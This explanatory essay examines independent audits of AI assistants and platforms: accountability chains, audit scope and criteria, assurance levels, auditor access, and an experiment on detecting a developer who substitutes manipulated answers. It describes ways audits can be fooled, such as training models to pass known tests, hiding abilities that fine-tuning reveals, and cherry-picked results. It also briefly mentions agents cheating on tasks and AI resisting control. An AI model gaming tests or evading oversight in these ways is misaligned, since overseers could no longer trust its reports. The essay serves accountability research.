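# Independent audits as a means of holding AI assistants and digital platforms to account

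## What an audit is and how it can hold a company to account

In an independent audit, an outsider examines evidence about a company's systems or conduct and reports whether the company meets a stated standard. Investors have long relied on audits of company accounts. Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies now want similar checks on AI assistants and digital platforms. AI assistants are general-purpose conversational products such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Platforms are online services that host, rank or find other people's content or goods, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines.

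The companies behind these products already publish reports on them, such as the "system cards" in which AI developers describe a new model's behaviour and risks. An audit adds a judgement from someone who did not build the product and, ideally, has no stake in its release. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observes that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, describes how this can happen inside an AI company when a safety team comes under pressure to test less, or to sign off early, so that a product can launch on time. The paper also argues that more openness would not solve the problem on its own, because companies have good reasons to keep some safety details secret and most readers lack the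 expertise to make sense of them. An auditor can read the secret material and publish a conclusion about it.

### Five links from a claim to a consequence

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the loose use of the word, which often means openness or good behaviour. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the same definition applies when the actor is a company.

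On this account, publishing documents does not make a company accountable, because no particular forum has to read them. Scholars disagree about whether accountability also requires the possibility of a sanction. Bovens thinks it does, because without it the actor is only handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", since an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still win redress for people, and bad publicity alone can end a career.

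An audit can do much to hold a company to account in such a relationship if five conditions are met. There must be a criterion, meaning the rule, threshold or claim against which the auditor judges the company. The auditor must gather evidence that bears on the criterion, and then give an opinion, a formal conclusion on whether the company meets it. The opinion must reach an audience, which Bovens calls the forum. Somebody must be able to impose a consequence if the company falls short.

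Suppose a company announces that its chatbot refuses to write extreme diet plans for users under 18. An auditor turns this into a criterion: the chatbot must refuse in at least 99% of test conversations from accounts registered to minors. The auditor runs 4,000 such conversations. In 40 of them, the chatbot writes the plan. In another 80, it declines but then offers a "sample menu" that is effectively the same plan. The auditor counts the menus as failures, calculates a refusal rate of 97%, and publishes the opinion that the chatbot does not meet the criterion. A regulator that can fine companies for misleading parents reads the opinion.

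Without the criterion, the company could call 97% a success. If the auditor read the company's policy but ran no conversations, there would be no evidence, and the opinion would only repeat the announcement. If the auditor handed over the transcripts with no opinion, the company could leave out the sample menus, count 40 failures and report that it had passed at exactly 99%. If the report went only to the company's lawyers, parents would go on believing the announcement. If the regulator had no power to act, and no parent, customer or newspaper cared, the company would not have to change anything.

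An auditor does not need the power to punish. Bovens notes that many public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but cannot enforce them; parliament does that by putting pressure on the responsible minister. The obligation to submit to an audit can also vary in strength. Bovens counts voluntary audits as accountability, with the actor imposing the obligation on itself. That seems right as a definition, but a company that volunteers for one audit can usually decline the next, and may do so just when the results would be worst.

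### Kinds of audit, and what is not quite an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes general guidance for auditors. The 2025 draft of its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. ISO sorts audits by who does them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation examines it, as when a hospital checks a software supplier before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, the examiner is a body outside both the auditee (the company or system under examination) and its customers and suppliers. The current edition, from 2026, counts certification audits and audits under statute or regulation as third-party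 audits.

Some people in the AI field use "third-party" more strictly than ISO does. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, reserves the term for journalists, independent researchers and others who have no contract with the company they examine. Its examples include *Gender Shades*, a 2018 project at the MIT Media Lab that tested commercial face-analysis software. A firm that the audited company hires and pays would be a third party under ISO's definition but not under AI Now's. ISO's usage is more common, and it leaves open how far payment compromises an auditor.

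The line between an audit and an evaluation is blurry. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. For example, a finding that a chatbot refused in 97% of tests is the result of an evaluation. An audit can include many evaluations, but it also needs a qualified examiner, a systematic process and a conclusion that gives other people assurance, meaning a justified degree of confidence. NTIA adds that anyone who presents an independent evaluation as an audit will need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. Many researchers ignore the distinction. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for standard reports on such work, treats "formal evaluations" and "audits" as the same thing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes the confusion to two communities using the word "audit" differently. Computer scientists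 mostly mean tests on a system's inputs and outputs, while other people mean a broader check of the system against norms and regulations. So when a company announces that an outside firm has audited its model, it could mean a week of automated tests or months of work inside the company.

An auditor can use red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. One success proves that a weakness exists, but the exercise does not usually show how often ordinary users would run into it. A red team that fails may have run out of time or ideas.

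Certification can follow an audit, when a body grants a mark or a status to a product or organisation that passed. Brundage and colleagues cite the mark of UL, a product-testing organisation, which appears on 22 billion products a year. Shoppers can read a mark easily, but it doesn't show the auditor's reasons or doubts. Government inspection differs from a private audit mainly in the inspector's powers. ISO counts government agencies among third-party auditors, but an inspector can often demand documents by law, and the inspector's agency may be able to impose the penalty itself, so that one agency handles most of the steps in holding a company to account.

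Policymakers are now considering nearly all of these at once. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, describes proposals for audits of particular uses of AI, private bodies that certify models, a single central tester, government approval before release, and assessors who work inside AI companies. It warns that a badly designed system could protect the companies more than the public.

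### Two lines of descent

Audits of AI assistants and digital platforms descend partly from financial auditing. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they owned, and by the early twelfth century the crown ran centralised audits and took accounts twice a year. A modern financial auditor, as the London School of Economics (LSE) describes the job, confirms an organisation's claims about its financial position and checks the systems behind those claims. The auditor works inside the company, reads confidential records, and in many countries can face liability for false assurance. Farley and Lansang (2025), writing in a Harvard law journal, want AI audits to follow this model. Governments would require and oversee the audits, and professional auditors would carry them out under established standards,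 covering the data, the model and its deployment. The analogy is useful but incomplete, because accountants have detailed and fairly settled rules about what a correct balance sheet looks like, and nobody has yet written comparable rules for most of what a chatbot does. Financial auditing also has an old problem, which Brundage and colleagues call the expectations gap. The public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor's actual task is narrower.

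The other ancestor is the audit study, a social-science experiment for detecting discrimination. Researchers send employers equivalent job applications that differ in one respect, such as whether the applicant is named Emily or Lakisha, and compare the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to economists at the US housing department in the 1970s, who used it to detect racial discrimination by landlords, and proposes using it on the algorithms of internet platforms. Latanya Sweeney had already found in 2013 that a Black-sounding name was 25% more likely than a white-sounding one to bring up a Google ad hinting at an arrest, according to course material from Penn HCI, a computing research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *Auditing Algorithms* points out that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords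 in general, and no single landlord mattered much, whereas an audit of a search engine targets one named company, sometimes with nearly the whole market. The paper therefore compares such an audit to investigative reporting or a prosecution, and predicts that the companies will fight back.

These histories explain much of the disagreement about what an AI audit should be. An auditor who follows the financial model sees inside the company but usually depends on it for access and payment. A researcher who follows the social-science model can work without the company's invitation and publish freely, but sees only the system's outputs, and no regulator or company has a duty to respond.

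### Why an assistant is a different object from a platform

Sandvig and colleagues opened with an example from the 1970s and 1980s. American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines, and arranged the search results to favour its own flights. Agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often an American flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Investigations followed, and in 1984 the US aviation regulator ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. The manipulation was discovered partly because many people were seeing similar search results.

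Conversations with an AI assistant are private, so this kind of discovery is much less likely. A teenager who receives a dangerous diet plan may be the only person who ever sees it. The company may have a record, but an outside auditor has to obtain it, persuade users to share their conversations, or start new conversations with the assistant.

The answers also vary. Assistants normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can bring a refusal once and a diet plan five minutes later. A screenshot proves that a failure can happen, but auditors need repeated tests to find out how often it does. Platforms have a milder version of this problem. Sandvig and colleagues pointed out that a personalised web page may never appear in the same form twice, and *Auditing Algorithms*, a later survey by Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), lists the changing and short-lived nature of platform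 content among the main obstacles to studying it. With an assistant, though, the user's own words shape the result, and a conversation can run to hundreds of messages, so an assistant that refuses a request in the first message may still grant it in the fiftieth.

Developers change the model, the software around it and the instructions it runs on, often without much notice. Brundage and colleagues warn that these changes can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change.

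The newest difference is that assistants now act for their users by buying things, sending messages and editing files. An auditor therefore has to check what happened in the world as well as what appeared in the chat. An assistant's message that it cancelled an order is poor evidence that the order is gone, so the auditor needs the shop's records or a realistic mock shop to test in. Even so, assistants and platforms are becoming more alike, because assistants search the web and platforms contain chatbots. The European Union's yearly platform audits have extended to ChatGPT since August 2026.

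### Comfort in place of control

Michael Power, an accounting professor at LSE, is the best-known sceptic about auditing. From the early 1980s, audits spread rapidly in Britain and North America beyond finance, into medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power attributed this to political demands for accountability and control, and warned that audits could satisfy those demands merely by reassuring people. Auditors can seldom check the work itself, so they tend to check the organisation's own systems for checking it, and organisations learn to produce what auditors look for.

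A complete chain is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because the criterion can measure the wrong thing. Suppose the company in the diet-plan example writes a policy on teenage users, makes an executive responsible for it and keeps minutes of a quarterly safety meeting. If the auditor's criterion is only that all three exist, the auditor gives a favourable opinion and the regulator is satisfied. All five links are then in place, even though nobody has counted the diet plans.

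Power never wanted to abolish audits. In a 1994 article for The Independent, he wrote that business and the public sector both tend strongly towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He objected that Britain had let a narrow idea of audit push out other forms of accountability, especially local and face-to-face ones. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) acknowledges gaps in his case and takes up three criticisms of his book: that it was too centred on Britain, that it lacked a theory of how the effects of auditing persist, and that it "sampled on the dependent variable". The last criticism matters most for applying the argument to AI. Power drew his cases from places where the audit society had already taken hold, so they can show how an audit becomes hollow but not how often that happens.

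## What an audit examines and against which standard

In early December 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Once an auditor is hired, someone still has to decide what the auditor will examine, which risks count, which criterion applies, what period the opinion covers and how sure the auditor has to be. A company that controls these choices can often get a favourable opinion that is true but misleading.

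### The model, the product or the whole company

An auditor can test a model on its own, or examine a product such as ChatGPT, which adds standing instructions, filters, tools, memory and monitoring to a model. The widest audit covers the whole company, including all its models and products, its computers, and the people who decide what to release.

Testing only the model can lead an auditor to overstate or understate the risk. A model that would explain how to make a weapon may be deployed with filters that reliably block the explanation, while a model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still help with them when other software splits the job into many small steps. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes in which an auditor assesses one part of a company correctly but wrongly generalizes from it to the whole.

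An audit can miss risks in at least four ways. The auditor may examine the company's safest system while the company runs riskier ones elsewhere, such as research models or versions with looser safeguards for particular customers. The company may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Or the auditor may check the public product, with its logins and usage limits, while a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from a poorly guarded server and run them without any safeguards.

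An audit can easily miss a company's internal models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which applies as of 15 July 2026, includes "Model 2", the company's most capable model at that date, which it used only internally. An auditor who looked only at products on sale would have missed it. A narrowly worded claim can also leave out internal models. Earlier that year METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses frontier AI, reviewed a claim by Anthropic about the risk of AI automating AI research. The claim covered only Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", so even full agreement with it would not have applied to a stronger model inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* avoids this gap by assessing the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

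Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the most important unit. They want a lead auditor to examine its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together, because evidence about each helps check the others. For example, a major training run that the company never mentioned should show up in its records of chip use. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

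The argument for company-wide audits is persuasive for risks that arise inside the company, such as theft or the misuse of an unreleased model. It is less persuasive for a parent who wants to know how a chatbot treats teenagers. That parent needs a thorough audit of the product as teenagers use it, and a company-wide audit might only sample that use lightly.

### Which risks count

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover at least four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes fraud, cyberattacks and weapons development. Unintended behaviour includes an agent permanently deleting important files or a system resisting human control. Information security covers sabotage and the theft of model weights or customer data. Emergent social phenomena are unintended harms that arise from interactions between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis and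 the facilitation of self-harm.

To test the list, they compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. The list covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. This is reassuring but not strong evidence that the list is complete, because the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The list also deliberately excludes slow changes that are hard to trace to one company's decisions, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

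The choice of risks matters most when a law or policy determines which risks the auditor examines. According to the same paper, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, covers emergent social phenomena, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers them only in part. An auditor who checked a developer against the two state laws alone could issue a clean opinion without looking at how its assistant talks to suicidal users. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools may have had a similar problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology says its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

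Auditors can also assess today's risks or a company's readiness for later ones. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds both awkward in his post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. Current risks may look unimportant until shortly before they become severe, while judging readiness depends on contentious assumptions about what future AI will do.

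### Who writes the criterion

ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, gives an example from hiring. An auditor can check whether a system selects people from different groups at similar rates, within a stated tolerance and by a stated method, but cannot audit the claim that the system is fair.

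NTIA reports an argument that audit criteria should be as close as possible to yes-or-no questions because auditors might be held liable for false assurance, as they can be in finance. Where no agreed standard exists, the auditor may have to weigh several factors instead, and readers then depend much more on knowing the audit's scope and methods. Yes-or-no questions also carry a risk, because the easiest ones to answer are often about paperwork. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* partly addresses this risk with a 2026 framework that includes a guide for scoring both how a company built a system and the quality of the results.

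Auditors can sometimes derive detailed criteria from a law, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) shows with New York City's hiring law. Auditors of frontier AI have much less to start from, so Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing on regulation, technical standards, industry practice, companies' own promises and the work of experts.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science is not yet developed enough to support the audits people are discussing. She says that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Her objection is strong for that kind of risk, but weaker for an audit of how often an assistant gives dangerous advice, because an auditor can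 count the answers.

Companies write many of the audit criteria themselves. Anthropic, for example, sets thresholds in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Reporting only one of these findings would mislead readers. Anthropic also notes in its August report that it had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. The change may have been sensible, but a company that sets its own threshold can move it to avoid crossing it. Platforms that define their own benchmarks for the EU's yearly audits could do the same.

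Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose the measures and decide what counts as failure. They also suggest that auditors register the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that neither side can change them afterwards.

### A claim about self-harm, made testable

Suppose a company says that its assistant "supports users at risk of self-harm". An auditor cannot check this as it stands, because "supports" could mean almost anything. The auditor might replace it with the following criterion:

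> The assistant fails in fewer than 1% of conversations in which an adult user writing in English discloses suicidal thoughts. It fails if it describes methods, encourages self-harm, or does not point the user to crisis help within its next two replies. This applies to version 4.1 of the consumer app, on default settings, from 1 to 14 March 2027.

The criterion now specifies a population, a threshold, a version and a date. Clinicians write a large pool of realistic scenarios, and the auditor draws 3,000 at random and runs them with simulated users. The assistant fails in 18 conversations, or 0.6%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate across the whole pool is below 0.9%, so the assistant passes.

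Now suppose that 300 of the conversations ran past fifty messages, and that these included 15 of the 18 failures. The failure rate in long conversations would be 5%, so the favourable opinion, though still true, would badly mislead the family of someone who talks to the assistant all night. If the company had persuaded the auditor to test only shorter conversations, the reported rate would have been about 0.1%. A better criterion would set a separate threshold for long conversations.

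The test would also need to catch the opposite mistake. An assistant that added a helpline number to every message would pass much more easily, but it would annoy people who were merely sad about a break-up and might lead everyone to ignore the number. The auditor could add a limit on how often the assistant treats ordinary sadness as a crisis.

Even a carefully written criterion leaves two difficulties. Simulated users may not behave like real ones, so the result depends on how realistic the scenarios are. And statistics cannot show that 1% is the right threshold. If the assistant had 100,000 such conversations a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures. Whether that is tolerable is a moral and political judgement, and there is no good reason to leave it to the company alone.

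### Why an opinion expires

An audit of last year's accounts can stay correct indefinitely because it covers a fixed period. But people usually read an audit opinion on an AI assistant as a statement about the assistant they are using today, which may have changed since the audit.

Every audit covers a limited period. METR's report on internal agents covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. The choice of dates can also determine which events an auditor examines. OpenAI set the dates in scope for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which answered seven agreed questions about a hacking incident. Even when the period is well chosen, an audit soon becomes out of date. By the time METR published its November review of Anthropic's July models, sixteen weeks had passed and Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which the opinion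 did not cover.

Brundage and colleagues want each opinion to have conditions attached, including the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the product. The opinion should also specify which changes would require a new review. In the self-harm example, the opinion might lapse if the company replaced the model, changed the filter that detects suicidal messages, or let the assistant remember earlier conversations.

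Conditions can also extend an audit opinion to later models. The claim in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned two Claude models, but Anthropic argued that it also applied to future models within a specified scope. This saves auditors from starting again after every small update, but someone must decide whether a new model falls within the scope. If the company decides alone, it is effectively extending the auditor's opinion of its own models.

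Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing parts of a company on different schedules because they change at different speeds. Auditors could review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would each trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as the product's settings and answers.

Monitoring finds large changes much faster than small ones. If an auditor ran 100 of the self-harm conversations every day, a jump in the failure rate from 0.6% to 5% would probably be obvious within days. A rise from 0.6% to 1.2% would mean roughly one extra failure every two days, and the auditor might need weeks to distinguish it from chance.

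Nobody has agreed on how big a change to an AI assistant should invalidate an audit opinion. If every filter adjustment did, no assistant would have a valid opinion for long, but if only a new model did, an opinion could remain valid after it stopped describing the product accurately. Aviation and information security already tie approvals to continuing conditions, but AI companies may update their systems far more often.

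In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), the research organisation GovAI proposes keeping outside evaluators inside the company continuously, with access similar to an employee's. They would first examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. This would help with findings going out of date and with undisclosed models used inside the company, though readers could still wait up to three months for new findings.

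### How sure the auditor has to be

Auditors in other fields distinguish "limited" assurance from "reasonable" assurance, which requires more evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor examines more and takes less on trust. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | What deception the auditor could rule out | Time and cost |
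|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, tested in several versions with filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of the company's statements, including those about training | None; the auditor can find only errors and glaring gaps | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices; decision records; samples of logs; a rerun of some of the company's own tests | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Some selective reporting, such as cherry-picked test results | Months; $1 million or more |
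| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, including weights, training data and computing records | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything relevant to risk, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware itself | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, including fairly small hidden training runs | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year |

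After three weeks of tests at AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful but does not show that the system lacks the ability. Some other fields would not count such a short engagement as an audit. At AAL-4, the evidence would be good enough for rival governments to rely on, for example if the United States and China agreed on basic AI safety standards and each suspected the other of cheating.

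In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level of current practice, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They counted METR's 2025 sabotage review among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

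Recent reviews vary greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". METR also had extensive non-public data for its November review of another section. Both reviews broadly agreed that the risk in question was low, so a reader who saw only the conclusions could easily give them the same weight.

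### Broad audits and shallow ones

The main argument for a broad scope is that there can be problems in the areas the auditor has agreed not to examine. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company keep a promise in form but not in substance. They want auditors to be able to widen the inquiry when they find something worrying, though an auditor who depends on the company's fee may hesitate.

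An auditor who has to examine everything may not do it properly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs the same roles as the development team, since it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. Few organisations could assemble such a team. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that the right mix of assessments depends on how close a model is to a dangerous capability, how the company deploys it and which risks are of concern. Developers have an obvious interest in keeping that choice flexible, but giving every model the same assessments would be wasteful.

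Buck sees little benefit in having one outside organisation both generate facts, for instance by trying to break into a company's servers, and analyse the available evidence and judge the overall risk. These jobs need different skills, and he objects to schemes that combine them, such as that of Brundage and colleagues.

Brundage and colleagues propose a partial solution in which a lead auditor would hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole, and individual audits could stay narrow as long as together they covered the company. Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers, which can afford several million dollars a year, but a serious one for smaller firms. The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money, at least quickly.

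A sensible compromise is to survey broadly and test selectively. The auditor would list all the company's important models, products and safety decisions, then spend most of the time on those whose failure would do the most harm. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state what the auditor left out and whether the reason was irrelevance, a lack of resources or a refusal of access. Without that information, readers may assume that the auditor examined a risk and found it low when the auditor had left it out.

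## What auditors need to see

In the self-harm example, an auditor could find the assistant's failures with an ordinary account on the app. The auditor needs the company's cooperation to find out whether real users encounter the same failures, whether the model or a filter around it is at fault, and whether the company already knew. Companies hesitate to cooperate, partly to protect trade secrets and users' privacy, and partly because an auditor with more access may find more problems.

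### From a chat window to the company's files

Researchers describe access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model calculates while it processes a text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to material around the model, such as its training data, its code and the developer's own test results.

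The boundaries are loose. Casper and colleagues count permission to fine-tune a model (to train it further on new examples) as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put most fine-tuning under grey-box access. An audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore tells readers little, and it is safer to list what the auditor could actually use. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty sources of information, down to casual conversations with employees. The main ones establish quite different things:

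| What the auditor can use | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The product's outputs | That a failure happens, and how often in the conversations tested | Failures that nobody thought to test for |
| Outputs with filters off, or from a version without safety training | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | How likely the safeguards are to fail |
| Word probabilities | How close the model came to a harmful answer that it did not give | Why it came close |
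| Activations and weights | Signs of what the model has registered, such as that a user is a child; unusual inputs that make it fail | Whether the signs mean what the auditor thinks |
| Permission to fine-tune | Abilities that safety training has hidden | Whether ordinary users could bring them out |
| Training data | Where a bias or a piece of dangerous knowledge may have come from | What the model learned from the data |
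| Logs | What happened with real users; which training runs took place | Anything the company did not record |
| Documents | What the company decided, and what it knew at the time | Whether staff followed the policy |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | What they do not know or will not say |

Files can also make the tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code that a coding assistant works with in real use. A score for how well the test conversations passed as real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the assistant cheated on its tasks did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic tests had not been misleading, though an auditor could not have known that in advance.

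The auditor also needs time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is long enough to run existing tests and try obvious attacks, but usually too short to design a new test or repeat one that broke. A longer evaluation causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model before its release. The auditor also needs to be able to send enough queries. Ordinary accounts limit how many messages a user can send, which can leave an auditor with too few answers to measure a rare failure.

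The same code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the level of access to the release. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information, and white-box access would suit cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

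### The case against testing outputs alone

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on outputs. They considered this too little for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Some failures appear only after an odd string of characters or a secret trigger phrase, so thousands of sensible questions may miss them. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a product refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters because a filter gives no protection once someone has stolen the model.

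White-box access gives an auditor better ways to search for harmful behaviour. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, and follow them step by step instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can reveal whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, because a few harmful examples can sometimes bring a hidden ability back. Auditors can also inspect training data. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

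Activations might even provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an assistant that may be pandering to its users' politics. An auditor who compares its replies to conservatives and liberals can find pandering but cannot rule it out completely. The auditor could instead train a classifier to guess a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the assistant is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This inference depends on a good classifier, since a poor one would fail even if the assistant were pandering.

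Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take the more modest position that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. Such access produces evidence about how the actual system behaves, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more. The two papers are compatible and differ mainly on what an auditor should ask for by default.

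Auditors and companies both have a stake in that question. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies and would benefit from wider access. While lobbying on the EU's AI law in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Their paper lists the techniques each kind of access allows but does not measure how much those techniques improve an auditor's conclusions. Later experiments have begun to measure this.

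### An experiment on access, data and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats access to a model's internals as one of three resources, along with data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power. If more queries could make up for missing access to internals, a company and a regulator could negotiate over how much of each an auditor gets.

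The researchers trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out the audits in place of human auditors. Each probe received the information that a given level of access allows, learned from examples with known answers, and was then tested on new ones. The researchers varied the access, the data and the size of the probe (their measure of computing power), and ran every combination 64 times. They then looked for combinations that gave equally good audits, which would mean that an auditor could trade one resource for another.

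The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap, a common measure of unfairness:

> Δ = | E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, a indicates which of two groups the person belongs to, and E means the average. Suppose a lender's model approves 30 of 50 applicants from one group and 24 of 50 from the other. The averages are 0.60 and 0.48, so the gap is 0.12. With so few applicants, the margin of error is about 0.19 either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the margin would shrink to about 0.02.

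The results fit this arithmetic. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps. Making the probe larger cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, the auditor mostly needs to see more outputs.

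In the manipulation task, by contrast, a dishonest developer answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to another input. A lender doing this might return an approved applicant's result when asked about a rejected one. The researchers chose substitutes that reversed the prediction but looked equally confident. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

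Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of data or computing power. Adding the numerical score behind each prediction raised the result by 0.08 on average. Among the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, the last added another 0.06 and the first another 0.05. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input, and the developer had handed over internals that belonged to the wrong applicant. With access to all of this information, the probes still averaged only about 0.69. Using more than 100 queries per model improved the results little.

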